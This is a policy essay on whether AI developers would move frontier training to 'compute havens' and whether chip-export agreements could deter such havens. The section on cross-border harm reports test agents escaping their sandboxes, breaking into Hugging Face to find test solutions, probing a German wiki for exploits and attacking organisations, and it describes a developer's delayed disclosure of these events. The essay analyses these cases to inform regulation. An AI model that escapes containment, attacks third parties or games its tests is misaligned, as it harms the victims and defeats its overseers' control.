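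*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), by Ederington, Levinson and Minier, may help most with the AI case because it explains why the effects are usually small. For most industries, pollution control is a minor part of total costs, and the industries with the highest control costs also tend to be the hardest to move. If Belfield is right about compliance costs, safety rules would likewise be a minor part of the cost of frontier training. But training is easier to move, since a developer can rent chips abroad without building anything. The percentages from manufacturing therefore can't be applied to AI, and they probably understate how easily a single training run could move.

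### What Bitcoin miners did

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to add transactions to the currency's ledger, and earn new coins when they succeed. Until 2021, China had more miners than any other country. That May, the government announced a crackdown, and provincial authorities closed mining sites over the following weeks.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, estimates each country's share of the computing power used to mine Bitcoin. It uses location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings.

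| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

Much of this four-month change would have appeared even if no machines had moved, because other countries' shares rise when China drops out of the total. Removing China from the April figures and leaving every other machine in place raises the American share from 16.8% to 31.1% and Kazakhstan's to 15.2%. Only the increases beyond those levels require relocated or new machines. Global computing power also fell sharply in June, which suggests that many Chinese machines were switched off at first. It had recovered by around the end of the year.

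The estimate of zero for China was also wrong, or at least didn't last. When China's share reappeared in the data that autumn, the Cambridge researchers inferred that many miners had continued in secret and probably disguised their locations. The estimates are also uncertain because the sampled mining pools covered less than half of the network.

Many miners still moved, and quickly, because a ban left them with nothing to gain by complying, as in the last row of the first table. They could also move more easily than an AI laboratory. Mining machines work independently, so a miner can put a few hundred in a shipping container and plug them in wherever there is power. Miners have no customers to keep, and a coin is worth the same wherever they produce it.

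Even so, the United States gained the most, because it had plenty of power and a legal system that miners trusted to protect their equipment. Kazakhstan offered cheap coal power, but it ran short of electricity and cut off miners in early 2022, and its share of mining fell. Miners who had just lost their business to a government order had good reason to care about legal stability as well as light regulation.

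### Chinese models trained in South-East Asia

The largest movement of AI training across borders so far has been by Chinese companies to South-East Asia. TechSpot, summarising a Financial Times report based on people with direct knowledge, says that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. They leased computing capacity from operators outside China that owned Nvidia chips. The shift sped up after April 2025, when the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

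In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, expected remote access to overseas data centres to supply about 24% of China's total compute by the end of the year, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips dos EUA* (2026). It put three-quarters of those centres in South-East Asia and forecast that the share would reach 31% by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that China had about 1 million H100-equivalents by remote access, out of a total of 4.6 million, and that the institute expected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million a year later.

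ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a lower estimate, putting remote access at roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, down from an estimate of more than a third in April. The lower share doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less. The estimates agree fairly well that China rents about a million H100-equivalents, and differ mostly in how much compute it has at home. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and a third of that is a little under a million. The November model has about 1.2 million in large rented clusters, which implies a total of about 6 million if that is a fifth.

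A million H100-equivalents could do about seven runs like the one in the worked example at the same time. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models, which is more than their share of its total compute, because they sit in bigger clusters than domestic chips. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

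All of these numbers are uncertain. According to iG, the Institute for Progress itself warned that remote access is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely say who their customers are or how much each one uses. Analysts often have to infer the tenants. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk thinks the company is probably ByteDance. Renting chips also doesn't prove that a company trained a frontier model on them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, but those laboratories could have either rented or smuggled the chips.

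Alibaba and ByteDance moved training abroad to get chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, in the early 2020s, demand for advanced chips fell in China when American controls tightened, and rose in neighbouring countries whose data centres could serve Chinese customers. DeepSeek is subject to the same Chinese rules as Alibaba and ByteDance, but according to TechSpot it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans, and it kept training at home.

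Alibaba and ByteDance would have had little reason to train models abroad to escape Chinese safety rules, because they still offer their models to the public in China. Chinese firms increasingly run their finished models on domestic chips, and since a US rule restricted renting chips abroad in November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive has said that its Qwen models will increasingly train on chips from its own subsidiary, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Bringing training back to China would make little sense if Alibaba had moved it abroad to escape regulation.

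This was regulatory flight only in the sense that American export rules made the chips hard to get in China, so it is little evidence of how many developers would leave to avoid a safety test. But it shows that a developer can move frontier training to another country within months while its engineers, headquarters and customers stay where they are. A government would be mistaken to rely on them to keep training at home.

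Demand for rented chips can also outgrow supply. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them.

### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright already gives some developers a reason to care where they train. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim over training but still argued that the trained model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability, a London company, had brought the model into the UK.

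The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing article, but held that this model was not one because it did not store or reproduce the photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Under the High Court's ruling, a British company could train a similar model abroad on photographs it might have no right to copy at home, then offer the model to British users without it counting as an infringing article.

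Copyright claims can cost much more than a safety test. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated books it had downloaded. If C is a billion dollars instead of ten million, moving would make sense even with no delay. Yet there is no evidence that Stability chose its training site to avoid British copyright law. It rented cloud machines, and those with enough chips were mostly abroad.

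The European Union tried to remove this advantage in the AI Act. Article 53 requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to honor authors' opt-outs from data mining. Under Recital 106, this requirement should apply wherever the model was trained, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by following lower standards elsewhere. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

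It is less clear how far this goes, because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own. A provider could have the required policy and still argue that EU law doesn't cover copies it made in Virginia or Tokyo. The Act at least lets the Commission bring a case against the provider without proving where those copies were made.

### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 a US government order gave Anthropic an unusually strong reason to consider leaving the country. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an export control directive on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. According to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026),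 the company could not separate users of a shared cloud service by nationality. It therefore disabled both models for all its customers.

Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the flaw minor and called the order a misunderstanding. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had more to do with President Trump's hostility to the company than with foreign use of AI.

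An opinion piece in CounterPunch urged Anthropic and other AI firms to move their headquarters and operations out of the country, to places where governments would give "non-interference pledges" in return for investment and a reasonable tax rate. A compute haven would make a very similar offer. In its own statement, Anthropic did not threaten to leave. The company complied, said it was working to restore access, and repeated its view that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

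Austria made the only serious public proposal. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission suggesting that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reports that he offered legal certainty, market access and capital but did not say how it could be done. According to The Next Web, he did not specify whether he wanted a European subsidiary, a stake in the company or something looser, and the Commission had not publicly replied when its article appeared. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* judged a move unrealistic because of the company's patriotic outlook and because the Trump administration would probably retaliate.

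Anthropic would have faced more safety law in Vienna than in San Francisco, because the EU has some of the most demanding rules for general-purpose models. Austria was therefore not proposing a compute haven. Pröll was betting that a company might accept stricter rules in exchange for a government less likely to shut off its products suddenly. The Bitcoin miners who chose Texas over places with laxer rules may have reasoned similarly.

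Anthropic did not move, and no other frontier developer has announced that it would leave because of the order. The episode is a weak test, however, because moving a laboratory takes far longer than such disputes usually last. The order would also have made leaving difficult, because sending the weights to Austria for Austrian engineers to run would have given foreign nationals the access that the government had forbidden.

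### What holds developers in place

People who doubt that developers would move can point out that few have done so. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a proposed California safety law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed that bill, but California passed a lighter one the next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Such threats are easy to make and may win a company a weaker law, so they are poor evidence of what it would do.

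Chips and power are the strongest reasons for developers to stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that the overseas capacity leased by large Chinese cloud companies would approach 4 GW by 2029, compared with 56 GW of data-centre capacity expected in the United States by the end of 2026. A haven could probably find 265 MW for one training run, but a whole laboratory would struggle to find enough chips and power outside a few large countries.

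A developer that moved to escape rules might also struggle to raise capital, because some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also provide their compute. These companies have data centres around the world but also large businesses in the countries whose rules the developer would be trying to avoid, so they might well refuse to help.

Staff are less of an obstacle to moving than the opposing case often assumes, because they can work remotely. Chinese engineers in China trained models on chips in Johor, Malaysia, and an American team could do the same with chips in a haven. Engineers who do move may go where they can get chips. A Shanghai investor told the Hindustan Times that without access to chips, China's best engineers might change jobs or leave the country.

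Rules that apply to sales are harder to escape by moving. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies around the world adopt European rules in order to sell in Europe. *The Brussels Effect* (2012) explains that this works best when a rule protects consumers in a particular market, because a company can move its capital but not its customers. Most of the AI Act's duties are of this kind. A company can still avoid them by giving up part of the market. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models from users in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation there, and didn't have to move its training to do so.

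These ties would be weakest for a developer that wanted a model for its own use, such as a trading firm or a company automating its own research, because it would have no customers to lose. If its home country started making developers wait months for permission to train, such a company could well be the first to use a haven, provided it had a billion dollars and could find someone to rent it 146,000 chips.

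## What a haven would mean for states that regulate

A model trained in a haven could do damage abroad even if its developer, such as a trading firm that built it for its own use, had no customers there. Belfield warns that a haven would threaten the security and economic competitiveness of the states in his proposed agreement, though he does not explain how. The model could attack systems in other countries, thieves could copy it from a badly guarded site, or its developer could sell dangerous capabilities to people other companies had refused. Companies under strict rules could also lose business to rivals without them.

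### How the harm would cross borders

Developers increasingly build agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. They test these agents in closed environments called sandboxes. An agent that escapes its sandbox onto the internet can reach computers in any country, but the victim's government has no authority over a foreign data centre where the agent is running. If that data centre were in a haven, the haven's government would have the authority to intervene but would have promised not to use it.

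In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and, over a weekend, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They reached some of its internal databases and service credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models had fixated on a narrow testing goal and inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions. Both companies are American, but if OpenAI is right, the agents picked their target for what it stored, so a French or Japanese company with the same files would have been just as exposed.

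In a less dramatic case that did cross a border, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for developers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July 2026. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit flaws in the site. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The case is therefore weak evidence that agents will do serious damage abroad, but better evidence that a company can have thousands of agents misbehaving in another country for weeks.

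Theft of a model's weights would spread the danger further, because the thief could run the model cheaply and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Belfield measures protection against theft with five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. He wrote in 2024 that no company met even the third, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, though that assessment may be out of date. He also expects developers to need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to keep out foreign states. A small haven might have no agency able to help, and American agencies could be reluctant to protect a company that had left to escape American rules.

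A developer in a haven could also sell the kinds of models that developers elsewhere restrict. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview model, which had set off a debate about cybersecurity, to selected technology partners and security companies. If a developer in a haven built a model with similar abilities, it could sell access to anyone who paid, and Anthropic's caution would only have delayed the wider availability of those abilities. No haven has a developer that could do this yet.

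A haven's government would have little reason to prevent any of these harms. Suppose it keeps $100 million in taxes and power sales from hosting a training run, and its lax rules add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $1 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion. A country with 1% of the world economy might bear $10 million of that, so on average the run would leave it $90 million better off and everyone else $990 million worse off. These numbers are invented, but with most plausible figures a small state would still collect all the fees and bear only a small share of the harm.

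### Undercutting and the race to the bottom

How much competitiveness a regulating state lost would depend mainly on how long its regulator took to approve training runs. Rules that require only tests and reports would barely affect competition. In the earlier example, $10 million of compliance costs is less than half a percent of the model's $2.4 billion in earnings, so a rival in a haven could not use the saving to cut its prices by much. But if a regulator took two months to approve a run, the rival could release a similar model two months earlier. That is a sixth of the twelve months before a newer model replaces the current one, and customers who had already signed up with the rival might not bother to switch.

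Governments might relax their rules to avoid this before any company had left. Suppose two states, A and B, each host one frontier developer. Hosting a developer is worth 4 points to a state. Each developer working under relaxed rules also creates risks that take 1.5 points from each state, because the harm crosses borders. If only one state relaxes its rules, both developers end up there.

| | B stays strict | B relaxes |
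|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −3, B: 5 |
| **A relaxes** | A: 5, B: −3 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If B stays strict, A gets 4 points by staying strict too and 5 by relaxing, because it gains a second developer, for a total of 8 points, and loses 3 to the extra risk. If B relaxes, A gets 1 point by relaxing too and −3 by staying strict. A therefore does better by relaxing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both relax and end up with 1 point each, although they would have had 4 each if both had stayed strict. This race to the bottom has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

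The race depends on developers being willing to move. Suppose that a developer moves to the laxer state with probability q. Being the only state to relax is then worth 2.5 + 2.5q points on average, which beats the 4 points from both staying strict only if q is above 60%. Being the only state to stay strict is worth 2.5 − 5.5q, which beats the 1 point from both relaxing if q is below about 27%. Above 60%, each state does best by relaxing whatever the other does, so the race goes ahead. Below about 27%, each does best by staying strict whatever the other does. In between, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

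The evidence on relocation suggests that q is low for rules that require tests and reports, and could be high for rules that impose a long wait or a ban. But governments have to act on their own estimate of q, so a company that doesn't intend to leave can still start the race if officials believe its threat.

Clear cases of this are hard to find. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the technical standards they needed were also late. The Union did not postpone the duties it imposes for the most advanced models, where a threat to leave would have been most relevant.

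Two regulators who understand the table can agree to stay strict, since both would gain. A haven would have less reason to join them, because it starts with no developer to lose and, if it is small, bears little of the harm. To get it to join, other states would have to offer it something or withhold something from it. Belfield proposes withholding chips, but states could also deny the haven access to their customers.

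### What market access could achieve

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must meet safety duties to reach customers in the EU, wherever they trained their models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. The Commission began on 29 August with binding requests for information, some about security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, it can then evaluate the model.

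For a developer in a haven, losing the European market would be worse than a fine. If the $2.4 billion in the example were the company's entire turnover, the maximum fine of 3% would be $72 million, and the Commission might struggle to collect it from a company with no European assets. Being shut out of Europe would cost the company $480 million.

That loss could be enough to change a developer's decision. Suppose the EU passed a new law barring any model whose training had not gone through an approved safety review. Moving to a haven would then cost $590 million instead of $110 million, before counting any risk to the chip supply. The move would pay off only if the developer faced a wait of nearly three months at home, compared with about two weeks if Europe still bought the model.

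The Brussels effect could carry European rules to customers elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which studied a draft of the EU's AI Act, argues that rules with a wider territorial reach affect more of a company's sales and so give it more reason to adopt them as its global policy. It found that the draft reached less far than the EU's data protection law, but that other countries could extend its influence by admitting products that met the European requirements. Frontier training seems well suited to the Brussels effect, because a developer that has spent a billion dollars on one model will usually sell the same weights everywhere. Tests done for Europe then also benefit customers in Brazil. Safeguards added after training may not spread this way, because the developer can switch them off country by country.

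The Commission may find these powers hard to use. Before it could enforce the Act, it met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without gaining access to the model, according to The Decoder. It now has stronger legal powers, but its AI Office has only a little over 140 staff, including more than 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It also faces pressure from Washington, where President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A small haven could not retaliate as the United States can, but the American government might retaliate on its behalf if the haven's developers were American.

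### What market rules miss

The hardest case for market rules is a model that its developer keeps for internal use. The Hugging Face breach has already led to a dispute over whether the AI Act covers such models. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report serious incidents applies only afterwards. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so its provider had duties under the Act, as Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out.

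A Commission official has taken a position between these two, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In the official's view, the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the law. The Commission may soon have to defend its reading, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that it was preparing formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if its reading prevails, the rules would apply only after the model had escaped, too late to prevent the harm.

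A developer in a haven could also publish its model's weights for anyone to download. The AI Act applies to models with systemic risk even if they are open, but a developer that gives its model away may have no European revenue to lose. The Commission could ban European companies from using the model, but it could not recall the copies that people had already made.

Sales outside Europe would continue unless other countries adopted similar rules. A developer that gave up the European market in the example would keep four-fifths of its earnings. A customer who bought help with hacking in one country could also use it against a hospital in another. If several large markets agreed on rules, the developer would have fewer places to sell, though one with a single rich customer, such as a foreign military, might not care.

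Regulators also need to know that a training run is taking place. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies renting out chips would check that notice before granting access. A haven would require neither step. The board also warns that developers could rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that track where hardware goes.

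The case for withholding chips is stronger on security than on competitiveness. Withholding chips could stop a training run in an uncooperative country before it begins, which market rules cannot do. Sastry and colleagues recommend using compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. Stolen weights and escaped agents are such risks, because both can cause harm before there is a product to ban. Lost business is a much weaker reason to act in advance, because a government can protect its companies at home by holding foreign models to the same rules.

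### How much danger a haven would add

A sceptic could object that a haven might make little difference if agents can already escape from two of the world's leading developers, both based in a state with a frontier AI law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a haven, and Anthropic has disclosed that one of its models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

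How much a haven would add to the risk of a serious incident depends on whether it attracts an existing developer or makes room for a new one. Suppose five developers each have the same yearly chance of a serious incident, and working in a haven doubles that chance. If one of the five moves there, the expected number of incidents rises by 20%. If a sixth developer starts up there instead, it rises by 40%. Both increases are worth preventing, but in either case most of the danger still comes from developers outside the haven, so a government that worried only about havens would be ignoring the larger problem.

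One reply is that the American incidents became public and led to investigations. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and in August it published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis the same day as the report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Other developers could read both and check their own sandboxes. A haven need not require disclosure or investigation, and El Salvador's rules already bar its AI agency from ordering an outside audit of a model's weights.

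The record of disclosure is less impressive in detail. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it first, and OpenAI has said it did not know until then. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Outside researchers discovered the agents on the German wiki, and OpenAI's leaders had known about them for weeks before the company said anything, according to a Reuters finding cited by The Next Web.

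European officials have incomplete information too. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The difference between the United States and a haven is therefore smaller than the reply implies.

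Some of the disclosure would have happened even if OpenAI had been in a haven, because Hugging Face would still have noticed the intrusion. HSF Kramer explains that British and EU data protection law can require a report of a personal data breach even when no human carried out the attack. But a victim can describe only what happened on its own machines. Investigators needed OpenAI's internal records to find out which agents were responsible and whether they were still running. OpenAI has its headquarters in California and customers in Europe, so authorities in both places have ways to demand those records. A developer in a haven with no customers abroad could withhold them, and its government could truthfully say that the company had broken no local law.

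## The proposal to sell chips only to states with safety rules

Belfield proposes selling large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI. The proposal relies on a haven's inability to make such chips itself. A developer there could keep its records from foreign investigators, but it would still need imported chips to train on. The threat of being refused chips would give a third country a reason not to become a haven. If it became one anyway, it would eventually be left without up-to-date hardware.

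### The argument in six premises

Belfield does not set out his argument as a list, but it needs six premises:

1. A compute haven would harm the security and economies of other states.
2. Frontier AI development needs large numbers of advanced chips.
3. A few states control the supply of those chips.
4. Those states share an interest in refusing chips to a haven.
5. A country that they refuse cannot replace the chips from elsewhere.
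6. The cost of refusing is acceptable.

If all six are true, supplier states can stop a haven and have good reason to. Belfield acknowledges that much depends on the second, and says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if extra compute stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train with far less compute or to spread a training run across many small sites.

The third premise has the best support today. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Belfield expects this concentration to last because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that the period in which suppliers can use it is getting shorter.

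The fourth premise is weaker. Belfield notes that supplier states already cooperate on chip controls against China, partly because they worry about Chinese capabilities and partly because they are American allies. A haven in the Gulf or Central America might not worry them in the same way. He therefore also relies on their fears of unsafe models and of being undercut, and adds that once an agreement existed, states would want to keep their own access to chips.

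Only states with safety rules need to worry about being undercut. The EU's AI Act applies in the Netherlands, and South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, includes safety duties for the largest models. The United States has no binding federal rules on frontier training, and Japan's 2025 AI law mostly promotes the technology.

US allies were slow to cooperate even on chip controls against China. The Diplomat (2023) reported that the United States had failed to win its allies' support before announcing its October 2022 controls, despite months of lobbying. The Netherlands mostly went along with limits on chipmaking tools but doubted the case for broader ones, and South Korea had not yet adopted controls. Allies could well find it harder to agree to refuse sales to a friendly country.

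### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would depend on an International AI Agency that does not exist yet. He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, keeps account of nuclear material and promotes civilian nuclear energy. The AI agency would write common standards for frontier development, check that countries follow them, and help spread the benefits of AI. It would first compare what companies do with what they have promised, then monitor data centres remotely, and perhaps eventually inspect them. He expected the agency's members to be US allies and not to include China.

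Members of the agreement could export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had checked and found compliant; a promise to regulate would not be enough. Members would have to follow the same standards and track their own chips.

Belfield proposes introducing the agreement in four phases. The table's last column lists Ansari's ratings of the tools, which come from a review of the engineering literature.

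| Phase | What members would do | Readiness of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Registry | Give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every change of owner | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| 2. Chain of custody | Hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, and audit owners at random | Physical inspection is possible now |
| 3. On-chip features | Require chips that can prove their location, limit their links to other chips, or stop working without approval | Software location checks are near-term, remote shut-off needs research, and limits on chip links are speculative |
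| 4. Withholding | Refuse chips to states that are not taking part in the agency | Export controls already exist |

The registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors could check it by inspecting a random sample of chips. Suppose the registry lists 1 million chips in a country but 100,000 are missing. The chance that 30 chips chosen at random are all present is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so an auditor who asks to see 30 has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the auditor can visit every site and the operator cannot fake a chip's identity.

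A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 km of Frankfurt. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

Other on-chip features are much further from being ready. Belfield suggests a chip that slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed digital certificate, and a system in which several governments must approve a large training run before the chips will start it. Ansari found no prototype of the joint approval system. For the least mature mechanisms, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, and then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,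 also judge that most verification methods need years of research, but say inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

Supplier states could refuse chips to a haven without waiting for the first three phases, as the United States did when it restricted sales to China without a registry or location checks. Those phases would make a refusal harder to evade, but the fourth requires only that supplier states license chip exports and be willing to deny licences.

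#### The way back, and the limits of the agreement

Belfield says the participating states could reassess a country that came into compliance, so it could regain access to chips. He does not say how long this would take or how many states would have to agree. Those details matter because a government has little reason to pass an unpopular law if it may never regain access.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has a more developed procedure. It puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list", publishes a plan agreed with each government, and removes each country once it has carried out its plan. The United Arab Emirates went on the list in March 2022 and came off in February 2024. Chip suppliers could copy this approach.

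The agreement would cover few products. Belfield cites an estimate he made with Sastry and colleagues that the chips in question are less than 1% of all high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. It would exclude phones, laptops and cars. The restricted chips' share has probably risen since 2024 as companies have bought more AI chips. Their share is also larger when measured by sales value, because advanced AI chips cost far more than most others.

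Countries could still buy advanced chips in small numbers. Belfield does not define a "large" quantity, but the worked example gives a rough idea of a possible limit. With 10,000 H100s instead of 146,000, the 100-day run would take four years. A cap of 10,000 would leave a country plenty of compute for its universities and hospitals while making frontier training impractical.

### Two other designs

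Trager, Harack and colleagues made a related proposal a year before Belfield, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. To be certified, a country would need adequate rules and a regulator able to enforce them. The US Federal Aviation Administration already does something similar in civil aviation. It checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can stop airlines from countries that fail the check from operating in the United States.

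The main penalty in this design is an import ban. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions. The ban would reach further than the EU's AI Act, because members could refuse a car designed with a haven's model even if the model had never left the carmaker.

Such a ban would be difficult to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban would also not affect a trading firm that uses its model only to buy and sell shares. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade rules allow such restrictions for safety or national security, as long as members do not use them to discriminate arbitrarily.

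"Chips for Peace", a proposal by O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, would offer countries more in return for joining. Members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. The benefits could include cheaper access to advanced models, computing capacity or cash. A central body would set standards and send inspectors, and members would assess one another. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose both hardware and software.

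| | Secure Chips Agreement | Jurisdictional certification | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An international agency that monitors companies and data centres | An international organisation that assesses laws and regulators | A central body's inspectors and other members |
| What an excluded country loses | Large purchases of advanced chips | Markets for goods made with its AI, and possibly chips | Chips, advanced models and shared benefits, and possibly cloud computing |
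| Who decides to withhold | Member states, using the agency's findings | Each member, through its own trade law | Not specified, but presumably the members |

All three designs make a country's access to chips depend on its safety rules, so a country can gain access by changing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a different option for American policy, a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of US allies. A country outside the club would get no chips however strict its safety laws were, so the strategy would give its government no incentive to pass them.

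### When the threat would deter a government

Suppose that a government is deciding whether to become a haven. Let G be its yearly gain from hosting foreign developers, V the yearly value of everything it would lose without new chips, and p the probability that supplier states refuse to sell them. The threat deters the government if:

pV > G

V includes the income from hosting, because a haven without up-to-date chips would also lose its customers. Chips already in the country would keep working for a while, so V is the loss once those chips are out of date.

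At the earlier figure of $100 million in taxes and power sales from each training run, G is $400 million for a haven that hosts four runs a year. If the country's other uses of advanced chips are worth $2 billion a year, V is $2.4 billion. The government should stay out of the haven business if it thinks the chance of a refusal is above 17% ($400 million divided by $2.4 billion).

The next table shows this threshold for three countries and how the other designs would change it. The import ban drives away half of the haven's business. In the last column, supplier states pay the country $200 million a year in benefits as long as it complies. All of these amounts are invented.

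| Yearly value of the country's other chip uses | Withholding alone | With an import ban | With benefits for complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 17% | 9% | 8% |
| $400 million | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| $100 million | 80% | 67% | 40% |

The threat of withholding chips puts strong pressure on a country with a large computing industry but little on one with little to lose. The Emirates would be closer to the top row and El Salvador to the bottom one. But El Salvador has too few chips to host a frontier run, so supplier states could stop it by refusing to sell more, even if the threat had failed to deter it. Benefits make the biggest difference in the bottom row, where $200 million exceeds the value of the country's other chip uses.

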